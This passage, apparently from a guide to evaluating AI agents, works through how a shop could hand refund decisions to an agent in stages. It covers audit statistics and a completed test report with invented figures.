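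The shop can hand the job over to the agent in stages. At first, the agent can decide real requests without acting on its decisions, and the shop can compare those decisions with what the clerks did. Then clerks can check the agent's drafts before any refund is paid. Later the agent can pay small refunds alone, and larger ones after that.

Limiting the size of refunds reduces the cost of an error, which lowers the required success rate. If a limit cuts the average loss from £76 to £46, the required rate falls from 95% to 46/50, or 92%, and 36 requests without a failure are enough to show it. Success on small refunds doesn't prove that the agent can handle large ones, which may involve different goods and more fraud, so large refunds need their own sample.

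Once the agent acts alone, the shop has to look for errors, because it will miss some wrong refunds if it watches only for error messages and complaints. In Huang's main baseline runs, 54% of wrong answers came with no rejected call, refusal or retry. Huang chose the tasks partly because he expected such silent failures, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

A random audit can catch them. Suppose a senior clerk rechecks 40 randomly chosen refunds a month, and the shop withdraws the agent if three or more are wrong. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the shop would withdraw it by mistake in fewer than one month in 100. If its error rate rose to 8%, the break-even point for small refunds, the audit would catch the change in the first month 63% of the time and within three months 95% of the time.

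The audit should cover the clerks as well as the agent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* lists human factors among six things that NIST says organisations should monitor. The shop can plant a few wrong drafts among the real ones and count how many the clerks catch. When the supplier changes the model, the shop should go back to checking the agent's drafts and test the agent again on new sealed requests.

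### A completed report

The shop tests the agent on its 200 sealed requests and fills in the blanks. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Deciding and paying refund requests, which take a clerk 12 minutes each, or 4 minutes to check a draft |
| Rule for unattended use | At least 95% right, shown with 95% confidence, and no payment to the wrong customer |
| Rule for checked drafts | A positive average saving after counting the errors that clerks miss |
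| System | The model version, instructions, tools and time limit planned for real use |
| Tasks | 200 requests drawn at random from three months of records, one per customer, sealed during tuning |
| Floor and ceiling | Paying every request in full passes 24%. A senior clerk passed 189, and the shop corrected the other 11 answer keys before the test |
| Grading | A program checked the payment records. A person re-marked 50 results and found no errors |
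| Score | 100 of 200, or 50% (95% interval 43% to 57%) |
| Repeats | On 40 requests run five times each, the agent always passed 15, always failed 14 and varied on 11 |
| Confidence | Right on 86 of 90 requests marked "sure" (96%, interval 89% to 98%) and on 14 of 110 marked "unsure" |
| Severity | 61 wrong amounts, 36 wrong refusals or referrals, and 3 payments to the wrong customer, one of them marked "sure" |
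| Checkers | Clerks caught 14 of 20 planted errors |
| Not tested | Organised fraud, languages other than English, the December peak |
| Decision | Clerks check the "sure" drafts for small refunds and handle everything else themselves. The agent makes no payments alone |

The agent clearly can't work alone on all requests. It can't yet work alone on the "sure" ones either, although its 96% is above the bar. With four failures, the shop would need 181 "sure" requests to show a rate of at least 95%, and it has only 90. One of the four failures was also a refund to the wrong customer, which the rule forbids. The shop may be able to prevent that error without a better model by allowing refunds only to the card used for the order.

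Having clerks check every draft would lose the shop nearly £11 per request on average. A score above one-third would be enough if the clerks caught every error, and the score here is 50%. But these clerks missed 30% of the planted errors, so an average of 15% of all requests would end in an undetected error.

Checking only the "sure" drafts works much better because few of them are wrong. If clerks miss a share m of the errors, the average saving across all requests is £1.12 − £1.52m. At m = 0.3 the shop saves 66p per request. It breaks even at m = 0.74, well above 0.52, the top of the interval for the miss rate when clerks catch 14 errors in 20. The saving is more sensitive to the agent's accuracy. If only 89% of "sure" drafts are right, the bottom of the interval for accuracy, the shop loses about 13p per request. Limiting the agent to small refunds at first turns this loss into a saving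 of about 32p, so the decision includes that limit.

The shop shouldn't rush to repeat the test for unattended use. If the agent's true accuracy on "sure" requests is 96%, it has a 12% chance of passing the 124-task test, while an improved agent with 99% accuracy would have an 87% chance. Meanwhile, the clerks' work on the small refunds will show which errors to fix first.
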